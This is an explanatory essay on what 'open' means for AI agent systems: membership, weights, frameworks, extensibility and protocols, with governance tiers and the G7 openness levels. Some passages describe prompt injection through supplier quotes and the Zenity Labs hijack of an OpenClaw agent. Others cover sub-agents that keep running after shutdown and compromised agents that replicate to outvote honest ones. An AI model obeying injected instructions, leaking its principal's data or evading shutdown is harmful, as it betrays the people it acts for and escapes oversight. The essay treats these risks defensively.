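# What "open" means in discussions of AI agent systems

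## Agents, models, frameworks and protocols: what can be called open

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan, act through tools and observe the results. An agent can answer a question about bolts, as a chatbot can, but it can also look up how many are in the warehouse, write to a supplier and place an order. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that 24 had been released, or had gained major agentic features, in 2024 and 2025.

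People call many agent systems "open" but mean different things by it. One vendor means that anyone can read and reuse the code, and another means that outside developers can add tools. A researcher may mean that strangers' agents can enter and leave the system, whoever owns the code. Each use is legitimate, but a reader can mistake a claim about one kind of openness for a claim about another. The first step in separating these uses is to look at the parts of an agent system, because "open" usually describes one part rather than the whole.

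### The parts of an agent system

For example, a manufacturer might need ten thousand steel bolts by the first of March. An employee in purchasing types the order into the firm's purchasing agent and sets a maximum price. The agent checks the warehouse records, asks several suppliers' agents for quotes, compares them and brings the best one to the employee, who approves or rejects it.

According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart already uses agents from Pactum for "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases a big firm makes, with thousands of suppliers. A system called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. Google's tutorial for developers covers both sides, with a purchasing agent that deals with a burger seller's agent and a pizza seller's agent.

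The purchasing agent is built around a model. Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The manufacturer probably has no copy and instead sends text to the model's developer over the internet and gets text back. Most of the thirty agents in the index run on a small set of closed models, mainly from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

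A model only turns text into more text. The agent framework is the software around it that runs the loop, connects the tools and stores the memory. In the bolts example, the framework builds a prompt from the employee's request, the firm's standing instructions (such as never paying in advance), whatever the agent has stored from earlier orders, and a list of tools. It sends this to the model. The model returns text that requests a tool, perhaps the stock database. The framework runs the query, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a finished recommendation. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a scheme for managing the risks of agents, lists tools, instructions and memory among the essential components of a single agent.

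An agent's framework can be open even when its model is not. OpenClaw, the subject of *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), is an open-source framework that gives a model access to a computer's files, command line and browser. The user chooses the model separately, either through a provider's interface or as a copy on a local machine. The same public code can therefore work with a model that anyone may download or with one whose weights the developer has not released.

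Software from different firms also needs a protocol, an agreed way of exchanging messages. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) separates protocols between agents from protocols that connect models with tools. The common choice for tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for linking AI systems to data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), now part of the Agentic AI Foundation, is for work that one agent delegates to another. The purchasing agent would read the warehouse database over MCP and request its quotes over A2A. It would first look at each supplier's Agent Card, a published description of what the supplier's agent can do, how to reach it and what security it requires. It would then see a task and its stages. The supplier's model, tools, memory and plan stay hidden because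 A2A, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, assumes that the other agent is opaque.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the deployer is whoever puts the agent into service. The manufacturer is both, but if it hired a procurement company to run the agent, that company would be the deployer and the manufacturer would still be the principal. The model, the framework and the tools may come from three other companies, each of which can open only its own part. Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze, a product from the software company HubSpot that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model, which comes from OpenAI. Even if HubSpot published all of its own code, that would not make the model's weights public.

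Once the purchasing agent writes to a supplier's agent, the two are part of a multi-agent system, which is two or more agents whose actions affect one another. The agents in such a system can also all work for one principal. In *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), for example, a buyer assigns a single purchase to several subagents, which negotiate with different sellers at the same time under a shared price cap, while a separate component ensures that at most one deal becomes binding. An agent ecosystem consists of the agents of many principals, together with the tools, registries and protocols that connect them.

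Someone could call the bolt purchase "open" for any of six reasons. The model's developer may have published the weights. The framework's code may be public. The firm may let outside developers supply tools, such as a credit check on suppliers. The protocol may be a public standard. Any supplier's agent may be free to send a quote, as in an "open tender". The request may also be loose, such as "find a cheaper way to fasten these panels", which leaves far more to the agent than an order for ten thousand bolts. The manufacturer could be open in some of these ways and not others. For example, it could take quotes from any supplier while keeping its code and model secret.

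### A test for claims of openness

A claim of openness is complete only if it specifies what is open, to whom, to do what, and on what conditions. For example, "The framework's source code is open to anyone to read, change and redistribute, provided they keep the licence notice" is complete. "Our framework is open" identifies only vaguely what is open and omits the rest.

Researchers already ask similar questions about AI models. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, observe that leading definitions of open AI specify who can perform certain actions, how (for example, without a fee or without asking permission) and on what part of the system. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, find that the debate increasingly concerns which elements developers disclose, to whom and under what conditions. With agents, the action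 needs to be specified separately because an outsider might look at the system, copy it, alter it, connect a tool to it, send it messages or sell it goods.

Consider the bare claim "our agent platform is open". A salesperson could truthfully make it in any of the following cases.

| What is open | To whom | To do what | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework's source code | Anyone | Read, modify and redistribute it | The terms of an open-source licence |
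| The tool catalogue | Outside developers | Publish tools for customers' agents | The vendor reviews each tool |
| The message interface | Suppliers' agents | Send quotes | The supplier has registered and signed a contract |
| The choice of model | Paying customers | Switch between several companies' models | The vendor supports the model |
| The finished product | The public | Sign up and use it | Payment and terms of service |

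A customer who expects to audit an agent's code but gets a catalogue of add-ons has not received what they expected, and must also decide which third-party tools to trust. Nine of the thirty agents in the index explicitly offer a choice of model, which is convenient but does not let users inspect any of the models. Public availability is the weakest sense of "open". Every agent in the index meets it, because Staufer and colleagues included only publicly accessible products, yet they class 23 of the thirty as fully closed. The developers of the other seven publish the agent's framework.

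"Open agents are risky" has even more divergent readings, since each way of completing the claim implies a different danger and remedy. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) defines an open agentic system by five properties: a language model plans the steps, tools change things in the outside world, memory persists between sessions, the system runs with privileged access to a computer or cloud service, and third parties can contribute tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is open by this definition. The index also includes Claude Code, but not among the seven whose framework is public, so it counts as fully closed there, even though the two papers don't disagree about any facts. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, "open" means roughly that outside developers can add tools whose code runs with the agent's privileges. The danger is a malicious or carelessly written tool, and the obvious precautions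 are to vet tools and reduce privileges.

If the speaker meant weights instead, the claim is that anyone can download the model, retrain it and build an agent for purposes its developer would have refused. Most of the harm would fall on third parties, though Paris and colleagues also mention attacks that require knowing a model's inner structure. Vetting tools would not help much here, and neither would the developer changing its mind, since it cannot recall copies that others have made.

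Someone who says "open agents are risky" may also mean that any supplier's agent can join a manufacturer's bidding. The worry is then that an impostor will quote low and never deliver, and the manufacturer would want proof of identity, or perhaps a deposit. Or the speaker may mean that the task is loosely specified. In that case the agent may take a step that no one foresaw, even if no outsider has access to the system, and the sensible precaution is a tighter instruction or human approval before any payment. A policymaker who reads only the phrase "open agents are risky" could mistakenly try to stop the impostor by restricting downloadable models.

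The test establishes what a speaker is claiming, but not whether the openness does any good, which is disputed. Smith and colleagues held a workshop with 75 registrants from universities, industry, government and civil society, most of them based in the United States. The participants shared a broad vision of the future they wanted, but their concrete proposals conflicted over whether openness is an end or a means, and whether it should be mandatory or depend on the circumstances.

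### Openness outside AI

Paris and colleagues suspected that AI had based its idea of openness too narrowly on open-source software, so they studied how other fields use the word. They searched three bibliographic databases for English-language articles from 1980 to 2024 with "open" or "openness" in the title. The search returned 555,216 abstracts, of which 224,123 remained after they removed duplicates and unsuitable entries. They sorted these into 80 topics with a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. They then read abstracts from the topics and chose at most two concepts from each, 98 in all. For every concept they collected at least five formal definitions, which they grouped into themes by hand. The concepts include open markets, open access, open-heart surgery, open fractures and open star clusters.

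Three themes of openness emerged. Interactivity concerns whether outsiders can access, inspect, distribute, reuse or collaborate on something. Freedom concerns reducing obstacles, interference and limits, as with a university that has no entry requirements or a mathematics problem that students can solve in several ways. Inclusiveness concerns fairness, diversity and sharing power and knowledge more widely.

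The taxonomy's second dimension is whether a definition names a property of the thing (a modular structure), an action that it permits (inspecting the code), or an effect that people hope for (transparency). Definitions of open AI mostly name actions. Paris and colleagues object that most people could not study an AI system properly even with every file, and that permission to inspect a system does not guarantee that anyone audits it. They recommend that a definition state the property, the action and the effect together. The four-part test also leans towards actions, so it helps to ask what makes each action possible. For example, a manufacturer may allow any supplier's agent to send a quote, but suppliers cannot use that permission if the manufacturer has never published an address to send quotes to.

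Several of the 98 concepts that Paris and colleagues identify bear directly on agent systems, including open source, open standard, open API, open system and the open-ended question or task. Multi-agent systems and agent frameworks are missing. The researchers mention published weights only in their commentary on AI, and the "external agent" in their overview diagram means any outsider. Their method partly explains these gaps, because a field needs many articles with "open" in the title to form one of the 80 topics. They also acknowledge that they may have missed concepts that rarely appear in the academic literature.

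One of their sub-themes, non-isolation, is nonetheless more useful for agents than for the models they had in view. Something is non-isolated when it has no solid boundary, so matter passes in or out whether or not anyone intends it, as with an open fracture. Unlike interactivity, non-isolation is involuntary, and they find that current ideas of AI openness leave it out. In the bolt purchase, both occur through the same channel. The manufacturer invites suppliers' agents to send quotes, which is interactivity. If a quote contains a sentence worded as an instruction, and the purchasing agent follows it and reveals the price ceiling without the manufacturer's consent, that is non-isolation.

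Paris and colleagues also warn against applying a conclusion drawn at one scale to another. Free textbooks do not make education accessible to someone who has no time to study. Similarly, a free framework does not by itself open the market in which its agents trade.

Six senses of "open" recur in writing about agent systems:

- open membership, of a multi-agent system
- open weights, of a model
- open source, of an agent framework
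- third-party extensibility, of an agent
- open-endedness, of a task or an environment
- open standard, of a protocol

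## Open membership: who may join a multi-agent system

A multi-agent system has open membership when agents that outsiders build or run may join and leave it. The bolt purchase has open membership if any supplier's agent may send a quote, but not if the only participants are the manufacturer's own agents for purchasing, stock and finance. Many arrangements fall between these two, such as a list of approved suppliers that changes once a year, and writers use different criteria to call them "open" or "closed".

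### From Hewitt's open systems to four kinds of society

In the 1980s, Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term "open systems" for networks of computers that belong to different people and organisations and keep running while their parts change. Nobody controls the whole network. Its parts deal with one another at arm's length, and since their records may conflict, they have to negotiate. If a supplier's database lists a delivery as complete and the manufacturer's lists it as missing, neither firm can settle the matter by correcting the other's files.

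Later definitions are narrower. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, count a multi-agent system as open if agents may enter and leave at any time, without necessarily notifying the others. They list such systems among nine unsolved problems for agents that predict one another's behaviour. An agent usually bases its predictions about another agent on a record of their past dealings. It has no record for a newcomer, and its record of an agent that has left without notice is misleading. For example, a purchasing agent might wait for a late offer from a supplier's agent that always undercuts the rest in the last hour, unaware that the supplier has left the market.

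This definition covers coming and going but leaves out who decides on admission. By 2001, researchers who studied groups of software agents as artificial societies had sorted them into four classes by their rule of entry:

- In an open society, any agent may join without restriction. The manufacturer publishes an address and considers a quote from whatever writes to it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, comes close to this.
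- In a semi-open society, any agent may join if it keeps to stated restrictions, or at least promises to. The manufacturer runs a portal where a supplier's agent must register and accept the delivery terms before it can quote.
- In a semi-closed society, anyone may have an agent, but only of a type defined in advance. An advertiser on Google can have software bid for advertising space on its behalf, but the software is Google's own Performance Max.
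- In a closed society, outsiders cannot bring in an agent at all. The manufacturer's stock and finance agents form one.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers cannot yet supply their own agents to Performance Max or to Advantage+, Meta's equivalent. This restriction is also the appeal of semi-closed societies, because the owner knows how every agent works even though anyone can take part. Fully open societies are flexible, while closed ones are more stable and easier to trust. The semi-open and semi-closed classes are attempts at a compromise. Semi-open societies are harder to trust than semi-closed ones, because an agent that has promised to respect the delivery terms can still break them.

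### The degree of openness

Theorists had traditionally used "open system" for any process that interacts with its environment. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Męski and Szreter, 2013) instead uses the term for a system that agents can join and leave without anyone having to redesign the rest. Few systems manage this perfectly, and entry rules don't specify how much trouble a newcomer causes the existing members, so the paper proposes a way to measure it.

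Take a model *M* of a system and an agent *a* that wants to join. Pasting *a* into the model and changing nothing else gives a larger model, *M* ⊕ *a*. It may not work, since the old members may have no channel to the new one. So choose a property θ that the system must have, for instance that every round of bidding ends with at most one order. The degree of openness of *M* with respect to *a*, under θ, is then the smallest number of steps that repairs the enlarged model:

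degree(*M*, *a*, θ) = min { steps from *M* ⊕ *a* to *M′* : *M′* satisfies θ and has as many agents as *M* ⊕ *a* }

Without the condition on the number of agents, one could "repair" any model by deleting the newcomer. A matching definition covers departures. The name is a little misleading, because a perfectly open system has degree 0 and a system with a high degree is hard to join.

The worked example is a puzzle by the cryptographer David Chaum. Some cryptographers have dinner, and either one of them or their employer pays the bill. They want to find out whether one of them is paying without revealing who. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he sees match or differ, but one who is paying announces the opposite. An odd number of "differ" announcements means that a cryptographer is paying. For example, if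 three diners' coins land heads, heads and tails, two of the diners see a difference. If all three tell the truth, the number of "differ" announcements is even, so the employer is paying. If one of them is paying, his announcement makes the number odd, but the others cannot tell which one was reversed.

In the standard version, where everyone broadcasts their announcement to the whole table, adding a cryptographer takes 54 steps, however many are already seated. The newcomer's two neighbours need new links (10 steps), the component that picks the payer needs another option (36), and the component that counts announcements needs another input (8).

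Without a broadcast channel, each cryptographer has to send the announcement privately to everyone else. Every existing member then needs a channel to the newcomer, at 10 steps per member, so the total for a table of *n* is 10*n* + 54. A table of three needs 84 steps and a table of a hundred needs 1,054. (One subtotal of 19 in the published count rests on items that add up to 15, so the constant may really be 50. The growth with *n* is the same either way.)

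Jamroga and colleagues also designed a version with degree 0, in which a newcomer can simply take part. Nobody has an assigned seat or identifier. In each round, a cryptographer either announces a coin toss or listens for one, and when exactly one announces and one listens, the two become neighbours. This continues until everyone has two neighbours. The cryptographers also settle who pays during the protocol. Each declares whether he wants to pay, and they repeat the round if more than one does.

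Jamroga and colleagues distinguish 54 steps from 0 steps, even though neither number grows with the size of the table, because any number above zero means that someone must work out a correct procedure for admitting people and carry it out each time. A purchasing agent with a hand-written list of suppliers' addresses differs in the same way from one that publishes a form any agent can fill in. Jamroga and colleagues also stress that how open a system is depends on who wants to join. A railway tunnel with a signal controller should easily take another train, but not another controller. Likewise, the manufacturer could add a fourth supplier with no changes and still need a major redesign to add a second purchasing agent with its own budget.

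The measure captures design effort. It has no separate term for whether the newcomer is honest, so unless θ itself deals with dishonest members, an impostor can join a degree-0 system as easily as a real supplier.

### Agents, tasks and types

In research on agents that learn by trial and error, "openness" covers more than membership. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) uses three types of openness from earlier work by Eck and colleagues. Agent openness means that agents join or leave, as when firefighting robots withdraw to recharge. Task openness means that tasks appear or disappear, as when new passengers request rides from a ridesharing service. Type openness means that an agent's capabilities, preferences or goals change, as when an employee is promoted and takes on new duties.

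In the bolt purchase, agent openness occurs when a supplier's agent drops out halfway. Task openness occurs when an employee adds ten thousand washers to the order. Type openness occurs when a supplier replaces the model behind its agent. This is the easiest kind to miss because the list of participants stays the same, but what the manufacturer learned about the old agent's reliability may no longer hold.

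Saleh Abadi and Soh also separate permanent changes from temporary ones. When an agent leaves for good, the team loses its part of the work, while an agent that leaves and returns has missed what happened in between. Both make it hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result. For example, a robot may spend several turns weakening a fire, then leave to recharge before a colleague puts it out. A learning method that rewards only the agents present at the end would give the first robot no credit.

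Saleh Abadi and Soh tested this in a small wildfire simulation on a three-by-three grid with two fires, in which agents stay in place and either fight a fire or do nothing. They ran two standard learning algorithms without openness, with each of its three types separately, and with all three together. They report unstable learning and markedly worse performance under openness. The simulation is milder than most real cases. Neither algorithm can handle a population without an upper limit, so they padded the inputs to a fixed size, and an agent that "leaves" can only do nothing for a while. All the agents also belong to one cooperative team, and the task would be harder if some had competing goals.

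### Change, builders and principals

The term "open" conflates three separate facts about a group of agents: its membership may change, outsiders may have built some of its members, and its members may act for different principals. Each can be true without the others. The wildfire team, for example, has a changing membership but no outsiders.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) calls a multi-agent system closed when it operates under one control plane, a single point from which someone can direct the whole system. An open system joins agents from many developers across different frameworks. "Open" here describes who built and runs the members, so an open system could keep the same twenty agents for years.

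An agent's builder and its principal can also be different parties. The manufacturer might buy its stock agent from one vendor and its finance agent from another, but both act for the manufacturer. Reid and colleagues treat this as one organisation deploying its own agents, with each agent's vendor as a partner. Conversely, two rival suppliers might subscribe to the same vendor's sales agent, so their agents have one builder and two principals. The manufacturer may then wrongly believe that it is getting independent quotes. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

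| Case | Does membership change? | Did outsiders build any members? | Do members have different principals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator that starts its own sub-agents | Yes | No | No |
| One firm's agents, bought from several vendors | No | Yes | No |
| A fixed consortium of rival firms | No | Yes, from each firm's point of view | Yes |
| PANDA | Yes, by certificate | Yes | Yes |

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a job into parts and starts other agents to do them, like the buyer with its subagents in *Parallelism or Concession?*. By Albrecht and Stone's definition this system is open, since agents appear and disappear throughout the job. By the definition at the head of this section it is closed, because no outsider's agent can get in. (A third-party skill could still bring an outsider's code into it, which is a matter of extensibility.)

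Changing membership is a risk even when a firm owns every agent in the system. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of multi-agent security, that many claims of robustness depend on the fraction of members an attacker controls, and that this fraction can change if members can create more members. Suppose a vote gives the right answer as long as fewer than a third of the agents are compromised. If two of ten are compromised, the vote is safe. If each of those two then starts two copies of itself, six of fourteen are compromised and the vote is no longer safe, even though no outsider has joined. Reid and colleagues describe another case, in which someone stops an orchestrator but its sub-agents keep running unseen. They propose a shutdown signal that passes down to every sub-agent, a time limit on each agent's life and a cap on how many can run at once. Requiring newcomers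 to prove their identity, the obvious precaution in an open tender, would not prevent these failures.

A fixed consortium of rivals is nearly the reverse. In 2025, Swift, the network that banks use to exchange payment messages, ran a trial in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. If each bank assigned an agent to such a scheme and no one else could join, it would be a closed society under the four classes of 2001. But each bank would have a reason to learn more from the others than it shared, and no bank could look inside another's agent. Closed membership would therefore not mean that the banks could trust one another's agents.

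PANDA, an architecture by Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), has all three features. It connects agents run by different parties, lets them find one another by capability, and forms small teams for each task. It has no central registry, and each agent keeps its own partial list of the others.

Every newcomer needs an existing member to vouch for it. The newcomer first proves its identity outside the system, for instance at a meeting where people exchange cryptographic keys in person. The member then signs a dated certificate that links the newcomer's key to its identity and advertised capabilities. Certificates spread through the network, so each agent can trace who vouched for whom. One or more founding agents, which Laws and Nita-Rotaru call genesis nodes, certify themselves or one another at the start. The idea comes from the "web of trust" in the encryption program PGP, and the Debian software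 project uses a similar method to decide who becomes a developer.

Each agent then sets how far its trust extends by choosing a starting point, either itself or a genesis node, and a maximum number of certificates in a chain. Suppose the manufacturer's agent starts from itself and has certified supplier A, A has certified B, and B has certified C. With a maximum of one, the manufacturer's agent deals only with A. With two it also deals with B, and with three it also deals with C. Because members can choose different limits, there is no single list of who is in the system, and an agent may be a member even if most of the others don't trust it.

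PANDA also deals with the silent departures in Albrecht and Stone's definition. Agents ping one another regularly. If an agent doesn't answer, several others try to reach it, and if they all fail, the network declares it dead and removes it from its lists. An agent removed by mistake can cancel the removal by announcing itself again. This is a sensible way to handle crashes, but it isn't a way to expel an agent that cheats.

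Of the four classes, PANDA best fits the semi-open one, since anyone who meets a stated condition may join. A certificate establishes that somebody checked an agent's identity, but not that a supplier will deliver its goods. The rule as Laws and Nita-Rotaru state it also puts no limit on how many newcomers one member may certify, so a dishonest member within reach could admit many of its own agents. Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. They report that agents' trust judgements stayed more than 99 per cent precise while members came and went, and that teams completed every task despite faults. However, the agents in such a test have no reason to cheat one another, as suppliers sometimes do.

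### Three tiers of governance

A firm deciding whether to deploy an agent will often find it useful to know which rules bind the agents that its own agent will meet. Reid and colleagues organise their report around this question, sorting deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, and it is dated 10 August 2026.

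| Tier | Who sets the rules | What the deployer can no longer do alone | The bolt purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | Nothing, in principle | The manufacturer's own purchasing, stock and finance agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that they join | Inspect every agent, join up the records, test the whole system, undo a commitment | Suppliers' agents under a standing agreement |
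| Open environments | No one for the whole; some participants adopt voluntary standards | In addition, rely on a shared identity system, agreed sanctions or an arbitrator | Any supplier's agent that finds the address |

"Open environment" here means a setting with no common governing authority. It does not refer to how much the agent knows about its surroundings.

Under singular governance, the deployer can set every agent's permissions, read every log, test the assembled system and switch it off. The agents can still fail to coordinate, and Reid and colleagues cite a study that traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to this problem. For instance, one agent may tell another in plain prose to book a flight without naming the departure airport, and the other may guess it. The deployer can fix this on its own by having its agents exchange forms with required fields.

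Under federated governance the manufacturer has these powers only over its own agents. It cannot read a supplier's logs, so it cannot reconstruct a dispute from its own records. It cannot put a supplier's agent in a test environment without the supplier's cooperation, and it may not know which model the agent runs on. It also cannot take back an order that a supplier has already acted on, or confidential data that its own agent has sent. Control now comes from the agreement or the platform, through shared identities, records that each side signs and nobody can alter undetected, joint tests, agreed definitions of words such as "delivery", and a cooling-off period before deals become final.

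Reid and colleagues illustrate the loss with a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through someone realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the new limit. Inside one firm this would be an embarrassing bug, and a colleague could reverse the purchase, but between two firms the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

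An open environment may have no process for resolving disputes. Nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents, make a supplier disclose anything, or shut down a misbehaving agent everywhere. An agent that cheats can return under another name. Reid and colleagues compare the problem with web security, where a free service called Let's Encrypt issues the certificates that let browsers verify websites. They find no equivalent for agents, and no single party with the authority or funding to create one. Protocols such as A2A let agents exchange messages even if their owners don't know each other, but exchanging messages doesn't show that an agent is trustworthy.

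A firm that still wants to deploy has two options. It can restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile counterpart gains little. For example, the manufacturer's agent could accept only a price, a quantity and a date, and have no power to pay. Or the firm can keep a more capable agent and have it deal with counterparts that have voluntarily adopted the same standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because several independent authorities operate in one domain. In either case, they recommend treating every counterpart as potentially hostile, even if it has been cooperative. PANDA's web of trust resembles the second option, since each agent decides which certificates to rely on and no shared contract backs them.

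The purchasing agent can therefore move between tiers without any change to its code. It is under singular governance when it asks the manufacturer's own warehouse agent about stock, and under federated governance when it negotiates with three suppliers under a standing agreement. If the manufacturer then invites quotes from anyone, every exchange with an uncontracted supplier takes place in an open environment. If the agent keeps all the quotes in one working memory, an instruction hidden in an uncontracted supplier's quote can affect how the agent deals with the other suppliers, including the contracted ones, or make it reveal their prices. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each counterpart.

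Reid and colleagues write that an organisation crosses into a tier by choosing to operate there, but judging by their own warning, it can also cross without choosing to. A manufacturer may design its agent to correspond with human salespeople and reasonably think of it as part of a system under singular governance. If one salesperson starts to answer through an agent, the system gains a member that the manufacturer neither built nor approved and might never learn of. Reid and colleagues note that the supplier side of Walmart's automated negotiations is still human, so at that scale this is a near-term prospect.

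An agent can also be drawn across the boundary. If a supplier's agent proposes moving the talks to another channel and the purchasing agent accepts, the agreement no longer covers the conversation. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers at the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from a bot they controlled. The manufacturer can block this at any tier by restricting its own agent to a list of permitted services.

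Most of this is still preventive. From published research and conversations with selected firms, Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and that customer-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs and strict limits. The framework is therefore more reliable for identifying which powers a deployer gives up, which follows from who owns what, than for predicting how often each failure will occur. It is also deliberately selective and does not prescribe particular controls.

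### What researchers have tested

Security tests ought to include strangers' agents if these pose different problems from a firm's own, but Yang and colleagues found that such tests almost never do. They searched the main security, AI and language-processing venues and several scholarly indexes, then followed citations backwards and forwards from the results. Removing duplicates and works outside their scope left 197. Of these, 115 were peer-reviewed or had at least ten citations by the cut-off date. They used the other 82 more sparingly, as signs of where the field was going.

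Of the 197, they identified 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. They read the papers for 43 of these and a software archive for the other, which had no paper. For each work they recorded where the attacker starts, how information and authority pass between agents, what goes wrong, and eight features of the system's design, one of which was membership and trust. Under that heading they noted whether the set of agents is closed or open, whether it changes during a run, and whether identities persist.

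Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works. The other two let agents start further agents, but only within limits and under a single administrator, so they are cases of an orchestrator and its sub-agents. By contrast, 39 of the works covered how agents coordinate, and 38 covered who can communicate with whom. Researchers have therefore studied the structure of these networks closely but have rarely studied who may join them.

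Yang and colleagues report no rate of agreement between the coders in their audit, and they plan to release the full corpus only with the final version of the paper. Fixed membership is fairly easy to recognise, though, and a handful of mistakes would not change the overall finding. The audit covers only security evaluations, so it is no evidence about tests of how well agents perform. Yang and colleagues also use "principal" for each separately addressable agent, whoever it works for, so an attack that crosses "principal boundaries" may involve two agents belonging to the same firm.

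Most of these benchmarks start with participants that already know and trust one another. They offer little evidence on how a system should admit an unknown agent, how trust in it should rise or fall with experience, or how to remove it. Removal may be the hardest for the manufacturer. The manufacturer can take a supplier off its list in a minute, but the supplier's claims may remain in the purchasing agent's memory, and a credential issued to the supplier months ago may still work. Yang and colleagues find that researchers evaluate this kind of recovery less directly than prevention.

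Some experiments approximate the problem by planting a hostile member in a group that the researchers set up. Reid and colleagues describe two. In WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, language-model agents try to identify the deceivers among them. The deceivers won 70 per cent of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In the other experiment, researchers added one persuasive adversary to a group of agents debating the answer to a question. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30 per cent of the group switched to a false answer. Both results support the advice to distrust a friendly stranger. But both experiments concern deception by an agent already in the group, and neither used agents built and run by separate parties with their own money at stake.

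The AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit organisation Sage, goes further in one respect, because its agents have dealt with agents that Sage did not control. It has run for more than a year, with agents based on several companies' models in a shared digital environment. When Sage asked them to interact with agents outside the village, they set up a public code repository as a point of contact, wrote files that other agents could read to find them, registered in public directories of agents, and revised their conventions when outsiders had difficulty. However, Sage controlled all the village's own agents, and the village is a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison, so the manufacturer cannot use it to estimate how often a stranger's quote would turn out to be a trap.

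## Open models: published weights, code and data

An agent that runs on a model with open weights need not have open membership, which concerns the other agents it deals with. For example, a manufacturer can run its purchasing agent on a model that anyone may download and still refuse quotes from strangers. "Open" is ambiguous even for the model alone, because a developer can publish the weights, code and data separately.

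### What a developer can release

To build a language model, a company collects a huge body of text, called training data, and writes training code that cleans the data and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Deployment code then loads the weights and turns a prompt into an answer. Most companies add documentation that describes the model's purpose, its test results and, in varying detail, its data.

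Someone who has only the weights and the deployment code can run the model, build an agent on it and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), but cannot find out exactly what text it learned from. The training code shows how the model was trained, but nobody can repeat the training without the data, and few could afford the computing power even with it.

Weights differ from source code. A programmer can find the line of source code that causes a fault and change it, but nobody can find such a line among a model's weights. Fine-tuning changes what the model does without showing why. François and colleagues, in *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observe that definitions of open-source software do not translate easily to AI. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), replace "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI", since most systems are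 free and public only to some degree.

### The G7's four levels

The digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, tried to standardise the vocabulary in a non-binding document approved on 29 May (G7, 2026). It sorts AI into four levels of openness. At every level, the developer releases the weights and deployment code free of charge. The levels differ in what else the developer publishes and what the licence allows.

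| Level | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Published | Published in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Published | Published, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; the developer then describes the missing data in detail | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for instance by business, country or purpose |

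This makes "Open Weights" narrower than in common usage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight if the public can download its parameters, whatever the licence, and "open-weight model" has that wider meaning here.

The difference matters for Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes its licence in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A business that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds 20 million dollars in any twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison approves of Moonshot calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", but by the G7's levels K3 is only Weights Available AI.

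GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is harder to classify. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian security company noze, the model's licence follows the short and permissive MIT open-source licence almost word for word but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models and earns more than 10 billion dollars a year must pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides the review's scope. The condition will apply to hardly any firm, but it still restricts a commercial use, so GLM-5.3 is also Weights Available AI. Its smaller sibling, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the plain MIT licence and counts as Open Weights AI. So did the previous model, GLM-5.2, according to an earlier noze article of the same title (2026), even though GLM-5.3 is the same base model with more training. By adding the clause, Z.ai moved down a level within about two months, though it still publishes the weights.

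Very few capable models reach the top two levels. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) names OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as a fully open system. OLMo belongs at the highest level if its weights, code and data all carry open-source licences.

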